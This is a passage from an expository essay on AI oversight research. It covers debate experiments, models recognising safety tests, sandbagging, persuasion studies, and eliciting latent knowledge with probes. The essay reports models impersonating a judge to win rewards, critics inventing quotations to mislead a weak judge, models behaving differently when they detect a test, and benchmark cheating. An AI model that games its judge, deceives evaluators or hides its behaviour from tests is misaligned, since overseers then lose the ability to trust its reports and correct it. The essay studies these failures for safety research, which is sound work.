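A judge can sometimes check a step without understanding it. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters agree that free functors are left adjoints of forgetful functors, and that forgetful functors and left adjoints are unique. Alice then denies that the free functor is unique. The judge can see that this contradicts what Alice has already accepted, even without knowing what a functor is. Irving and colleagues expected this example to leave readers uneasy, and it probably should,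 because a judge who doesn't know what the words mean could easily miss a term that changes its meaning between one line and the next.

Many conclusions depend on weighing several kinds of evidence. Alice can summarise the evidence and let Bob challenge any part of the summary. This works well if the judge only has to add the parts together, but the judge may not know how to combine them. Irving and colleagues suggest that a more capable system might even use a sound method of reasoning that people don't have yet. It would then have to convince the judge that the method is sound, which might be impossible.

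Debate has a further problem with claims that depend on chance. Suppose Alice supports her energy plan with a simulation in which the price of gas falls every year for thirty years. If the price is as likely to rise as to fall, no single year looks suspicious, but the whole run has a probability of about one in a billion. If the debate narrows to one year, the judge will find nothing wrong. Bob could point to the overall pattern in this case, but Irving and colleagues doubted that misleading simulations always contain one, and they left the problem open.

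Under this proposal, the judge would reward a debater who shows that a question is too hard to settle. Developers would notice if systems claimed ignorance about everything. They might not notice if systems did so too rarely, because one debater could detect that the other's confidence was unjustified and still be unable to prove it.

Some knowledge may have no steps to debate. A doctor who has seen thousands of scans may be able to tell that one looks wrong without being able to say why. If Bob had learned to recognise bad energy plans in a similar way, he might be right more often than any human expert. But he could only give the judge a low probability that the plan will work, and Alice could reply with a high one.

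## What experiments with human and machine judges show about debate

The theorems about debate assume that the debaters play perfectly and the judge gets the final check right. In experiments, the debaters are usually language models, and the judge is a weaker model or a person hired online. Researchers mostly compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer to the judge unopposed.

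Early experiments mostly used short stories. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a design in which the debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and the judge hasn't. The debaters argue for different answers to a question about the story and can show the judge certified quotations. In the alternative, consultancy, the judge hears from one consultant, who argues alone and is as likely to defend the wrong answer as the right one. A judge who guesses is therefore right half the time under either procedure. Carro and colleagues summarise the results. In 2022 Alicia Parrish's team found that short debates didn't make judges more accurate. In 2023 Julian Michael's team hid the text from the judge and found that debate worked better than consultancy, at least when people rather than GPT-4 did the debating.

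In 2024, Akbir Khan's team got good results with language models debating about a text that was again hidden from the judge, and judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. But when Zachary Kenton's team tried tasks that year where the judge could see everything the debaters could, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Debate had therefore helped mainly by giving judges information they lacked. That is useful, but the club player looking at the engine's pawn push can already see the whole board and lacks the ability to understand it.

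### People judging unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues tested debate without a hidden text. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules). Participants picked the statement they thought was true, then picked again after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words. Other participants questioned a single copy that argued for one of the statements. The study collected 507 human judgements across five versions of the experiment.

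| Procedure | Right before | Right after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate, then a group vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | 0.028 |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

The p-value, adjusted for the number of tests, is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the procedure made no difference. By this standard, debate made individual judges more accurate and consultancy didn't. But 57.6% is low for a choice between two statements, since random guessing would average 50%.

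The starting figure also depends on the design, because Carro and colleagues balanced the groups so that about half of each began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. The percentages for debate fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before reading and 53 afterwards. If all 92 had ignored the debate and tossed a coin for their second answer, their accuracy would have risen to 50% on average, a gain about half as large as the one observed. A simple 95% confidence interval around the final score runs from roughly 48% to 68%, so it's not certain that they did better than chance.

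People in the consultancy group started at 51.3%, so they couldn't have gained anything by guessing again. The debate group's final score was nine points higher than theirs. If the consultancy group had about 80 members, as its percentages suggest, chance alone would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that debate helped people than that debate helped more than consultancy.

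Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit seemed to transfer to related questions. For instance, someone who read a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft then answered a question about a crash in 2000. A p-value of 1.0 is not evidence of transfer. The researchers point out that people scored almost the same on the related questions as on the debated ones, but the interval for the difference runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so the benefit could have transferred fully or not at all.

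The results on confidence look more useful. Across everyone who had read debates, 61.3% of judgements were right, compared with 74% among people who put their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. An overseer could therefore act only on confident verdicts, though just 27.6% of verdicts met a threshold of 85. After consultancy, people were more confident but no more accurate.

Voting also did well, which fits the theoretical argument for juries. The researchers calculated these results by grouping the answers of people who had judged debates, not by running a separate experiment. Accuracy didn't improve when people discussed the debate with one another, going from 63% before the discussion to 62.2% after.

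### Models as judges

If debate is used to supply rewards for training, models will probably have to do most of the judging, because training needs far more verdicts than people can give. Carro and colleagues showed the same debates to models and got mixed results. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

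The larger models already had most of the facts, so they had little room to improve. To make them more like mistaken people, the researchers assigned some of them a false belief about the topic. Sonnet then picked the right statement 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers told each model to answer from the assigned point of view but also to change its mind if the arguments were good enough. A model that kept the false belief may not have been persuaded, or it may only have been following the instruction to answer from that point of view.

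Panels of judges were no safer when every member was the same model. In panels of seven copies of Sonnet, judges in a correct minority switched to the wrong answer 16.5% of the time, while judges in an incorrect minority switched to the right one only 8.6% of the time. With seven judges drawn from different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. The judges in the mixed panels also had different personas, so it's unclear whether the models or the personas made the difference. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven didn't reliably help.

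### Rhetoric that moves verdicts

In both experiments with human judges in 2026, language models wrote the debates. Carro and colleagues asked whether an ordinary debate helps, while Gefei Liu and colleagues asked in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* what happens when one side uses rhetorical tricks. They generated 68 debates about detective stories with known solutions. One debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and neither could invent evidence. In 64 of the debates, the researchers had one side's later speeches rewritten to exploit a particular bias:

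- Anchoring: the debater keeps returning to information the judge saw early on.
- Fallacies: the debater uses bad reasoning, such as a false choice between two options.
- Jargon: the debater sounds technical or legalistic without adding substance.
- Verbosity: the debater says more.

The side defending the true answer used the tricks as often as the other side. Each of 369 people judged one debate without having read the story, with a small bonus for naming the culprit.

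The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for the four tricks ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but none was individually statistically significant, because far fewer people saw each one. The study therefore shows that at least some of these tricks work on people, but not which ones.

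Liu and colleagues also selected the debates for influence, keeping a manipulated debate only if at least one of six language models moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. The 8.6 points therefore probably overstate the effect of an average attempt at these tricks. But training also selects for influence. A debater rewarded for winning will repeat whatever worked, and it will have tested its methods on the actual judge, perhaps thousands of times. The effect could therefore be larger than 8.6 points in debates used for training.

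Judges were also right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain this gap, because it never varied within a story. The truthful side spoke first in two of the four stories, and the other two may have been harder to solve. Carro and colleagues had the debaters write simultaneously because earlier work found that model judges favoured the second speaker.

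About 30% of the people who saw a manipulated debate could afterwards identify the side that used tricks. They voted for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Learning to spot manipulation might therefore protect judges, but the researchers asked about the tricks only after the verdict, when people may have been looking for faults in the side they had already rejected. A second pattern may be easier to use. People who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. Nobody has tested whether telling judges to focus on physical evidence makes them more accurate.

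### Training a model against a critic

None of these debaters had been trained to win, although training is the main purpose of the original proposal. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported the first success with such training, again with a text hidden from the judge. An attempt the year before had produced no significant gain.

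A team at Google DeepMind removed the hidden text in August 2026. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, started from reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model takes the place of human raters. They added a critic, so that training worked as follows:

1. The generator, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, receives a competition-style maths problem and writes a solution.
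2. The critic, which is the same model with different instructions, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The generator's reward is its share of the votes, and the critic gets the rest. If six votes out of eight favour the generator, it earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
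5. Training adjusts the model in both roles. The judge is frozen, meaning that it never changes.

The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress, except in one comparison run, where they based the generator's rewards directly on those answers. In another comparison run, they trained the generator with the same judge but no critic. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems by itself. The generator started slightly below that score and soon passed it.

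At its best point, the generator was right 72.6% of the time without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% with verified rewards. Kenton and colleagues express this as a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 45%. With one more decimal place:

(74.74 − 72.63)/(77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11/4.67 ≈ 0.45

OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments used the weak supervisor's own score as the zero point for PGR. Here the zero point is the score of the generator trained without a critic. With the judge's 66.7% as the zero point, the PGR would have been 56% without a critic and 76% with one. The 45% is also sensitive to small changes in score, because the whole gap is less than five points. If the score with a critic had been one point lower, the PGR would have been 24%.

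The two-point gain is small, and it comes from pooling four debate runs and three runs without a critic. The researchers did only one run with verified rewards. They calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

A developer often couldn't find the peak. The researchers located it by checking the generator's answers at each stage of training, but someone training a model on questions with no known answers would see only the judge's votes. Without a critic, those votes became steadily more favourable while accuracy rose, peaked and then fell, so a developer who trusted them would have kept training as the model got worse. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak. This stability matters more than the two points, because the developer could stop at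 almost any time after the peak and still get a good model.

The generator without a critic had learned to fool the judge, most successfully by writing comments in its solution as though it were the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions did this 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments meanwhile shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the generator didn't develop this habit, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared that a problem was flawed.

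### Critics that take over the debate

The critic could fool the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour longer text. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably produces this behaviour by default. They prevented it by penalising critiques that exceeded 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. But an honest critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle mistake to a judge who can't find it unaided.

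In most runs, the researchers told the critic to confirm correct solutions and to criticise only errors that affected the answer, but these instructions didn't keep it honest. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because it earned points only when the judge voted against the generator. It picked out steps that the generator really had skipped, but it also quibbled about the wording of problems.

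The team then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The critic began to bluff, inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the generator had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the generator reply helped the weakened judge produce a generator nearly as accurate as the ordinary judge had produced with a single critique. However, the generator and critic both behaved worse, writing in capital letters and making accusations.

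Another test compared learning to recognize correct solutions with learning to convince the judge. The researchers trained one critic to say whether solutions were right, using the correct answers, and it learned to do this fairly well. They rewarded another for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly. This is evidence against the idea that truth has a natural advantage in debate, although the judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from.

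The team also told the generator to give wrong answers. Training soon overrode the instruction, presumably because solving the problem was an easier way to win votes. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test. A model that has been told to fail, and whose solutions sometimes reveal this, does not closely resemble one that has learned to hide what it is doing.

### When a critic helps the judge

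A developer can also add a critic without training anything. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it. A second copy of that model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model decided whether the answer was correct. For comparison, the proposer argued for its answer with no critic. This is a fairer comparison than a consultant who must defend a false answer half the time, because the proposer always defended its own answer.

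The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct answers and incorrect ones. They also read samples of the transcripts to see how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the answer themselves.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 98% |
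| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 31% |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 53% |

Debate clearly helped in three pairings, although the gain for the largest Qwen model fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions. In those three, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, but in the other two it was no better, so it could not help the judge. The debater was the stronger problem-solver in all five pairings, so that alone was not enough for debate to help.

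Elasky and colleagues add a second condition, that the judge must treat the critic's claims as something to check. The judges that didn't benefit tended to summarise them instead. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether either alone would be enough. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a post about the same research, the team instead suggests that the judge has to be above some threshold of capability. That threshold can't just be the share of problems the judge can solve, because the two puzzle judges benefited and could solve 12.5% and 28.8% of their problems, while the two programming judges that didn't benefit could solve 59% and 52% of theirs. With only five pairings, either explanation could be wrong.

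In the three successful pairings, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's. The debate mostly passed the critic's opinion on to the judge, which is good when the critic is honest. This critic was allowed to agree with the proposer and was not rewarded for winning, so it had no incentive to mislead the judge. Elasky and colleagues advise developers to check in advance whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge. This check requires questions with known answers, so developers can't run it on problems beyond any human expert.

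### Where the results conflict

DeepMind's most encouraging finding was that the judge remained reliable during training. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, found the opposite in a similar experiment. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. When it had two turns, it called the solution correct in the first and attacked it in the second. The judge rejected more and more correct answers.

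The model's answers still improved, becoming more accurate than with consultancy but less accurate than with verified rewards. This is possible because training compares each attempt with other attempts at the same problem. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of correct answers and 3% of incorrect ones. It wrongly rejects 90% of correct answers, but they still receive higher rewards on average, so the model learns to produce them. That might satisfy a developer, but an overseer who wants to know whether a particular answer is correct would learn almost nothing from the judge's rejection.

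Wells and colleagues blame the rules of their debate. The critic gained by persuading the judge that an answer was wrong, even when it was right, and it also spoke last. DeepMind's main experiment had the same two features, so they can't fully explain the difference. Kenton and colleagues point instead to the task. The Qwen model could already solve most of the problems, and they think this is why Wells's team cut the model's reasoning short. DeepMind's word limits seem at least as important, because its own critic had also come to dominate before the team imposed them. The judges differed too, and when Wells and colleagues used a stronger one, it deteriorated more slowly. They ran each version only once, so some of the difference could be luck.

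The studies also differ on whether the critic needs training. In DeepMind's preliminary trials, a critic that didn't learn alongside the generator was no better than having no critic, and sometimes worse. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) reports that an untrained critic was enough. The group imitated training by generating many answers and critiques and selecting those that did best with the judge. On programming problems, selecting the answers the judge rated highest lowered accuracy when there was no critic. Adding a critic reversed this effect, but selecting the most damaging critiques didn't measurably improve accuracy further.

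Both findings could be right. Arcadia Alignment chose among a few dozen answers to each question, so its method couldn't discover a trick that works on every question, such as impersonating the judge, which DeepMind's generator did. An untrained critic may be good enough until the generator finds such a trick. Arcadia Alignment suggests something similar, and cautions that it used only 28 questions.

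Replies to the critic have had no consistent effect either. Elasky and colleagues found that the first critique accounted for all of the benefit. At DeepMind, a reply helped only the weakened judge. In Arcadia Alignment's experiments, a reply helped on programming and puzzles but hurt on mathematical proofs in Lean. These results fit poorly with the theory of debate, which relies mainly on later rounds to narrow the dispute to a step that the judge can check. But none of these experiments required the debaters to narrow the dispute. The judge read one short exchange and gave a verdict on the whole answer, so the results are better evidence about criticism than about the protocols in the theorems. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, have begun testing prover-estimator debate with trained models.

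The size of the capability gap might explain some of the remaining differences. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the judge is only moderately weaker than the debaters. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters in capability to learn from them, and the small open models may have been too weak to follow them. This account doesn't easily explain the results for people, who still benefited even though the researchers thought the gap was probably largest for them. The researchers also didn't vary the gap while keeping everything else the same, and people differ from small language models in many other ways.

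None of these experiments tested a human judge against debaters trained to win that judge's vote. Carro and colleagues' debaters had no such training, and Liu and colleagues chose the rhetorical tricks themselves. DeepMind's critic found one of those tricks, verbosity, without anyone suggesting it, but its judge was another model. All the tasks also had known answers. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it much harder to tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones when the question is a matter of judgement, as it would be for officials judging a debate about thirty-year energy plans.

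## Systems that respond to being tested, and evidence from inside them

The debate experiments recorded what models did while researchers were watching. Like any test, they are a guide to ordinary use only if the models would behave the same way unobserved. Engineers who load a bridge with lorries can assume this, because the bridge holds the same weight either way. A health inspector can't, because the kitchen may be cleaner on the day of her visit. If the staff can always tell an inspector from a customer, her findings apply only to inspection days.

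A language model can break the assumption in the same way if it recognises a test, has some idea of what the evaluators are looking for, and acts on it. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". It may do no harm, just as a student who knows she is sitting an exam can still answer honestly, but it can also distort results in either direction. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may behave well because someone is testing it, or badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

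In the earlier example, 300 clean tests for sabotage put the rate on similar tasks below about 1%. If the system recognises nine in ten of those tests and never sabotages the ones it recognises, only the other 30 are evidence about what it does when it believes nobody is watching. With 30 clean tests, the upper limit on the sabotage rate in that situation is nearly 10%. The evaluators don't know which 30 tests those are, or that there are so few.

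### How well models recognise tests

Li and colleagues, who include researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, gave 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. The transcript's score was the share of the model's answers that pointed to a test. For each model, the researchers then calculated how often a randomly chosen test transcript would score higher than a randomly chosen one from real use. Guessing would give a result of 0.5, and telling the two apart perfectly would give 1.

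The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model in each company's family scored highest, with scores rising from 0.76 to 0.89 for Anthropic, from 0.76 to 0.87 for Google and from 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI. Current models can often tell a test from real use, but they still make many mistakes. Those mistakes help evaluators, because a model that misbehaved whenever it classified its situation as real use would sometimes misbehave in a test.

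The researchers' measurements may partly reflect writing style. Every model they checked rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and which model wrote a conversation explained about 11% of the variation in scores. The real conversations also came from public collections, which may not resemble what a company's own customers send.

Asking the models directly, as Li and colleagues did, creates a more basic problem. They treat the result as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, but this holds only if the model answers honestly. A model could deliberately answer wrongly to hide its ability to spot tests, and the researchers say nobody has checked for this.

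There is also evidence that models bring up testing unprompted. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. In that report, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of its runs on tests for scheming. Anthropic found that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. Apollo Research has also described OpenAI's o3 reasoning about the test instead of the task. This emerged from training aimed only at capabilities, so evaluation awareness may develop even when developers do nothing to encourage it.

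Other developers' models show the same ability. Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can tell when they are being evaluated, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI reported more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from the newsletter thezvi. The trend isn't always clear from one model to the next. In Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.8, the model mentioned being tested more often than its recent predecessors did, but a second measure gave the opposite result. Anthropic seems confident the second measure is wrong, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*.

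Developers still rely partly on such tests when they judge whether a model is safe. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties. Anthropic rated the misalignment risk of its later model Mythos 5.2 "low", and thezvi tentatively agrees with that rating in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. These verdicts may well be right, but they would be more convincing if the models couldn't recognise the tests behind them.

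One response is to watch models doing real work. OpenAI monitors its models during training and when its own staff use them, and it uses auditing agents to look for misbehaviour, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). The staff's tasks are real, so nobody has to make them look realistic. But a model might also behave better whenever it expects someone to read the logs, and the logs cover only the work that staff give it.

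### Scores that are too low or too high

A model that recognises a test could also fail it on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This matters most where a low score is reassuring. For example, if a model does badly on questions about making biological weapons, its developer may release it with fewer safeguards. Van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models can be made to underperform strategically. Li and colleagues name sandbagging as a risk but don't measure it, so their results don't show that any model does it unprompted.

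It is easier to suspect a model of sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, than to prove it. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some high-level biology tests, and thezvi worries about sandbagging there but admits that the worry is a general one. The small drop could also be due to chance or to changes in what the model refuses to answer. Evaluators who suspect a model of hiding knowledge could train it briefly on a few correct answers. A few examples can't teach a whole subject, so a large jump in its score would suggest that the model already had the knowledge. The jump might also mean that the model had been misreading the question format, and the absence of a jump wouldn't rule out sandbagging.

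Recognising a test can raise a score too. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how METR counted cheating. The effect is usually much smaller. Anthropic lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, from 83.97% to 83.73% after an improved check flagged three more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. In a version where several copies of the model worked together, the check flagged 11 answers. Anthropic reran those problems with the leaked material blocked, and the model still solved eight.

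### Misleading answers without any intent to mislead

Training on human approval favours mistakes that evaluators miss, so a model can also become harder to evaluate without recognising tests or trying to fool anyone. Chandna and colleagues found a serious fault in the best-known evidence for this, the story questions in the 2024 study by Wen and colleagues. But the study also included a programming experiment, which doesn't depend on the shortened stories used for those questions.

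Wen and colleagues noticed that people checking a program usually wrote two or three simple tests. They therefore trained a model to write programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, as a stand-in for human approval. Ten students with programming experience then had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests.

| Programming experiment | Before training | After training |
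|---|---|---|
| Students' verdicts that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Incorrect programs that students accepted | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The students approved 14.3 percentage points more of the trained model's programs than of the untrained model's, although the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness doesn't explain the difference. But those programs had more tangled logic and were harder to read, so students relied on their own tests, which incorrect programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test a student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its mistake was easy to spot.

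The model could have produced this result without having any idea about the students. Programs that fail in obvious ways don't pass simple tests, so training removed the obvious failures and left the others. The experiment is also old, and it used a small model and an unusually weak reward. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for correct answers instead, it misled people far less often. Developers who have a thorough set of tests should use it, but for a thirty-year energy plan they could base the reward only on evaluators' approval.

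### AI against professional persuaders

In June 2026, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and other universities published a much larger study of how well current models can change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a person or a model that argued for it, and then rated it again. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

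| Human persuaders | AI's advantage (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 8.2 | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| Best performers from a tournament of online workers | 5.6 | 4.1 to 7.1 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 | 3.1 to 6.1 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 4.1 | 2.5 to 5.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 | 4.3 to 7.5 |

The human debaters, four of them world champions, had generous help. They chose the policies and were paid to research them, and the most persuasive could win £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

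In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers with professional fundraising experience increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from the amount it wrote. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of about 37. Groups of persuaders that made more claims also changed people's minds more.

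Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they read was inaccurate. This is the most worrying result for anyone who hopes that human judges will favour the side with the truth. It fits the finding by Gefei Liu and colleagues that rhetorical tricks, perhaps including verbosity, influence verdicts in debates.

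Still, the participants were giving opinions on policies and had not been asked or paid to find errors. A judge with time to look things up should do better. The AI's effect also shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading matters less when an overseer has to approve a plan the same day. The experiment with slower, shorter messages suggests an easy precaution, limiting how much a system can write to the person judging it. But an honest system may need more room to explain something difficult, as the word limits in DeepMind's debate experiment suggest.

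### The diamond in the vault

A judge who checks every claim against the evidence can still go wrong if the system controls the evidence. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that operates a high-security vault to protect a diamond. Part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show if the AI carries out a given series of actions. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, and the AI searches for actions that lead to videos they would approve.

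Some plans keep the diamond safe. Others let a thief take it and tamper with the camera so that the diamond still seems to be there. Both kinds of plan produce videos that look the same, and the actions may be too complicated for a person to follow. But to predict the video correctly, the predictor had to represent the fact that the camera would show something false. It therefore contains the information that people need, and the problem is how to extract it.

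An obvious approach is to add a reporter, another network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The developers train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Two different kinds of reporter would do perfectly in this training. A direct translator converts the predictor's information about the scene into human terms, while a human simulator gives the answer a person would believe after watching the video.

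| What happens | Correct answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief visibly takes it | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and the camera hides the theft | No | No | Yes |

The two reporters differ only in the third row, which people would label wrongly because the video would fool them. More labels for the first two kinds of scene wouldn't help, and labels for the third would make things worse, since training would then reward the human simulator for copying the mistake. The developers could tamper with some cameras themselves and label those scenes correctly. This would rule out a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer, but not one that simulates the developers, who knew about the tampering. That reporter would still be wrong about any trick the developers couldn't have detected.

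This worst-case argument shows that human labels can't guarantee an honest reporter, but it doesn't show that training would produce a dishonest one. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that a reporter would learn to translate, because the predictor already contains a model of the scene. They wanted a method that would work even if the reporter didn't learn to translate.

It has proved difficult to find a way to train a reporter to answer honestly. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. This would seem to penalise the human simulator, which says "yes" whenever the video shows a diamond, whatever has happened behind the camera. But a reporter could vary its answers a great deal without being any more honest. It could treat the internal state as a random number, use it to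 pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible after watching the video, and answer as if that situation were real.

*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a different approach that the centre tried later. The aim is still to distinguish a diamond that stays in the vault from one that only appears to, but without relying on a reporter's answer. Roughly, overseers would look for cases where the model predicts a picture of a diamond for a different internal reason than usual. They could be suspicious of the reason without understanding it, but they would need a way to recognise which differences matter, since even a new cleaner in the vault might change how the model reaches its prediction.

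### Reading activations and changing them

An examiner can't open a candidate's head to see whether she knew the answer. An evaluator with a copy of a neural network can record its activations, the numbers it computes at each stage between receiving a prompt and producing a reply. She can also change them. A common way to read them is with a probe:

1. Collect some inputs that have a property, such as being part of a test, and some that don't.
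2. Run the model on all of them and record its activations at one stage.
3. Find a direction in the activations along which the two groups differ.
4. Check whether that direction also separates inputs that played no part in finding it.

If *z* is the list of activations and *v* is the direction, scaled to a length of 1, then the probe's score is *z* · *v*. For example, with two activations, if *z* = (3, 4) and *v* = (1, 0), the score is 3. Real models have thousands of activations at each stage, but the calculation is the same.

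A probe that passes the last step shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, the evaluator can subtract (*z* · *v*)*v* from the activations while the model is running. In the example this leaves (0, 4), which has no component along the chosen direction. If this changes the model's behaviour, and removing an equally large component along an unrelated direction doesn't, the information probably affected the behaviour.

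In 2026, Anthropic used a similar intervention on Claude Opus 4.6, inhibiting the model's internal representations of being tested. It reported "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", mainly cooperation with harmful instructions from operators and with misuse, and limited effects on its other tests. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's two possible explanations. One is that the model may behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests. The other is that reasoning about whether a request is a test may be part of how the model identifies misuse. In that case, it would do the same with real users, and the tests would be accurate.

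thezvi thinks it shouldn't be difficult to find out which is right. Evaluators could look for the same representations in real conversations where somebody was attempting misuse. If they were usually present there too, the second explanation would become more likely.

When Anthropic checked the intervention, it found that inhibiting the representations made the model mention tests less often, as intended, but often had little effect on its unstated awareness of being tested. The behaviour of a model with no idea that it was being tested might therefore differ by more than the experiment found. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which changing similar directions altered behaviour that matters for safety, which makes the general finding more credible.

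### Four grandmasters learn from AlphaZero

A probe needs examples of what it is meant to detect. Smith's surviving point applies here, because nobody can collect examples of a quality they don't know exists. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to get round this problem with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became better than any human. They wanted to find ideas in the program that people didn't already have, and then teach them.

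Instead of starting from human examples, they compared the lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with those it had considered and rejected. They worked as follows:

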